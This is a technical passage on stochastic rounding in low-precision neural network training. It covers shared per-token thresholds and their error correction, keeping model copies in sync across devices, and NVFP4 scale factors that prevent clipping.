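Giving all the gradient entries of a token one threshold, as Wang and colleagues did in the experiments described earlier, cuts the number of draws by a factor of several thousand in a large model. The price is correlated errors. Suppose entries i and k of a token have covered fractions Pᵢ and P_k of their gaps. With a shared threshold, both round up whenever the one with the smaller fraction does, which happens with probability min(Pᵢ, P_k). The covariance of their errors is therefore

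Cov(eᵢ, e_k) = Δ²(min(Pᵢ, P_k) − PᵢP_k)

When 0.3 and 0.6 are rounded to whole numbers, the covariance of their errors is 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.12, a correlation of about 0.53. The covariance is never negative. If the fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each error's variance averages Δ²/6 and each pair's covariance averages Δ²/12, so on average half of each error's variance is shared across the token.

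Whether this does harm depends on which errors the next operation adds together. Each entry of the weight gradient is a sum over tokens, and different tokens have independent thresholds, so this sum is exactly as accurate as with independent draws.

The activation gradient, which the layer passes back to the previous layer, is a sum over the entries of a single token. Its entry i contains the error Σⱼ Wᵢⱼeⱼ, and if every pair of errors has covariance c, sharing the threshold adds a variance of

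c·((Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ)² − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²)

If a row has 1,000 weights of 0.01 each, the first sum squared is 100 and the second sum is 0.1. With evenly spread fractions, the total variance is about 500 times the variance from independent draws. If half of the weights were −0.01 instead, the first sum would be zero, and the shared threshold would halve the variance. The extra variance thus comes from the row's nonzero mean.

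The error then becomes part of the gradient that the previous layer receives. That layer draws its own thresholds and cannot cancel the error, so errors build up as the gradient moves back through the network. To find where the problem arose, Wang and colleagues shared thresholds differently in the two backward products. Using one threshold for a whole training example ruined the gradients when they did it for the activation gradient. When they did it only for the weight gradient, the errors stayed close to those of per-token sharing.

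Their correction uses the rounding errors, which the computer can calculate as it rounds. It averages the errors of each token to get ε. This common error adds ε·Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ to entry i of the activation gradient, so the computer subtracts that amount after the 8-bit multiplication. If all entries of a token are 0.3 and the shared threshold rounds them all up to 1, then ε is 0.7, and subtracting its effect recovers the exact result. The gradient stays unbiased because ε averages to zero over the random draws.

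The full version also removes each channel's average error over the tokens of an example (a channel is one position in a token's list of entries). The table gives the final validation loss, along with the size of the activation gradient's error relative to the BF16 gradient at the top and bottom of the 12-layer model.

| Gradient rounding | Validation loss | Error, top layer | Error, bottom layer |
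|---|---|---|---|
| None (BF16) | 4.892 | – | – |
| Nearest | 5.106 | – | – |
| Stochastic, independent thresholds | 4.929 | 0.111 | 0.572 |
| Stochastic, one threshold per token | 5.055 | 0.228 | 0.877 |
| One threshold per token, corrected | 4.919 | 0.103 | 0.476 |

The corrected gradients had smaller errors than gradients from independent draws and took less time to compute. A training step of Llama 3.1-8B took 3.01 seconds with the full correction, 10% less than with independent draws. In a calculation on an artificial layer, the correction reduced total variance by 40% to 63% but made 17% to 27% of the outputs noisier.

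The training runs were short, at about 33 million tokens each, and could detect only loss differences of about 0.05 or more, so they don't distinguish the corrected method from independent draws. At a loss of 4.9 (a perplexity above 130), the models were also still early in training, whereas the convergence bounds predict that bias matters most late in training. Wang and colleagues ran the larger models only to measure speed.

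Adam squares the rounded gradients, which adds the rounding variance to its running average v. In the same experiments, this variance made up at most 9.4% of v late in training, which would shorten Adam's steps by at most about 5%.

### Copies of the model on several devices

When several devices train one model, each usually holds a copy of the weights, computes gradients on its own data and applies the average of all the devices' gradients. The copies stay identical as long as every device performs the same update. Stochastic rounding of the weights makes the copies differ unless the devices use the same random draws.

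The BF16 weight of 1.0 from the earlier example jumps to the next value about once in 78 steps, but if each device draws its random numbers independently, the jumps come at different steps on different devices. After 5,000 steps, two copies of this weight would typically differ by about 0.09. The updates do not bring the copies back together, because every device applies the same average gradient. That average is also no longer the gradient of any single model, because each device computed its part at different weights.

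Ozkara and colleagues saw this drift in their BF16 runs. Stochastic rounding of the weights needs high learning rates to do well, but without shared draws, training tended to diverge at those rates. At lower learning rates, training remained stable but ended with a worse validation loss. The problem affects only weights that exist in several copies, so it doesn't arise for a weight stored on a single device when the model is split between devices.

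Gradients, unlike weights, need independent random draws on each worker. In the earlier example of 100 workers that each round 0.3 to a whole number, independent draws keep the typical error of the average to 0.046. If the workers share one draw, they all send 0 or all send 1, and the typical error is 0.46. Ozkara and colleagues therefore keep two random states on each device, one shared by all devices and one of its own. The device switches to the shared state for the weight update and then returns to its own.

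Some random number generators make such coordination easier by computing each number from a key and its position in the array. With such a generator, Wang and colleagues get identical thresholds however they divide the work between devices.

AWS's *PyTorch NeuronX Environment Variables* describes a mode on Amazon's Trainium chips that applies stochastic rounding to every internal conversion from FP32 to a shorter format. Common BF16 settings turn this mode on automatically, and its single seed is 0 by default. If all devices draw the same random sequence from that seed, their copies of the weights stay in sync, but the errors from rounding gradients before averaging them may not cancel. The mode also applies to the forward pass, where unbiased rounding of the activations doesn't give unbiased outputs.

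### Scale factors that prevent clipping

Random bits cannot prevent clipping, so the scale factors have to. Panferov and colleagues set out how to choose NVFP4's two levels of scales so that stochastic rounding never clips. The 32-bit scale A for the whole array and the E4M3 scale B for each block of 16 entries are

A = (largest entry of the array) / (6 × 16/17 × 448)

B = the E4M3 value nearest to (largest entry of the block) / (A × 6 × 16/17)

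The computer divides each entry by A·B and rounds the result to FP4. Since the largest FP4 value is 6 and the largest E4M3 value is 448, this choice of A makes the largest block scale exactly 448.

The factor 16/17 allows for the rounding of B. Round-to-nearest in E4M3 can shrink a number by a factor of up to 16/17, as when it turns 1.0625 into 1. If A is 1 and the largest entry of a block is 6.3, the block scale without the factor would be 6.3/6 = 1.05, which rounds to 1. The entry would then stay at 6.3, and the computer would clip it to 6 every time, a bias of about −5%. With the factor, the scale is 1.116, which rounds to 1.125, and the entry becomes 5.6, which is inside the range.

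The safety margin reduces precision somewhat. Rounding the E4M3 block scale up instead of down can put the largest entry as low as 5.33, which makes the grid 12.5% coarser than necessary.

MS-EDEN, which randomizes the rotation and the scales, needs a different margin because its correction factors sometimes raise a block scale. Panferov and colleagues therefore cap the scales at 256 instead of 448 before applying the factors. They also skip stochastic rounding for scales too small for the normal E4M3 range, to simplify the code. This introduces a bias, but only in blocks at least 32,000 times smaller than the largest in the array.

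### Measuring the bias of a whole recipe

Checking every shortcut by hand is laborious, but repeating the backward pass many times measures the bias of a complete recipe. Panferov and colleagues checked MS-EDEN this way, and NVIDIA's recipe and a simplified version of TetraJet-v2 also passed the test.

The test can reveal a bias only if the bias is larger than the noise left after averaging. If the noise in one pass is as large as the gradient, averaging 1,000 passes still leaves noise of about 3% of the gradient's size, which hides any smaller bias. The test also covers only the backward pass, so it would not have detected the failure with three random bits, which came from rounding the stored weights.
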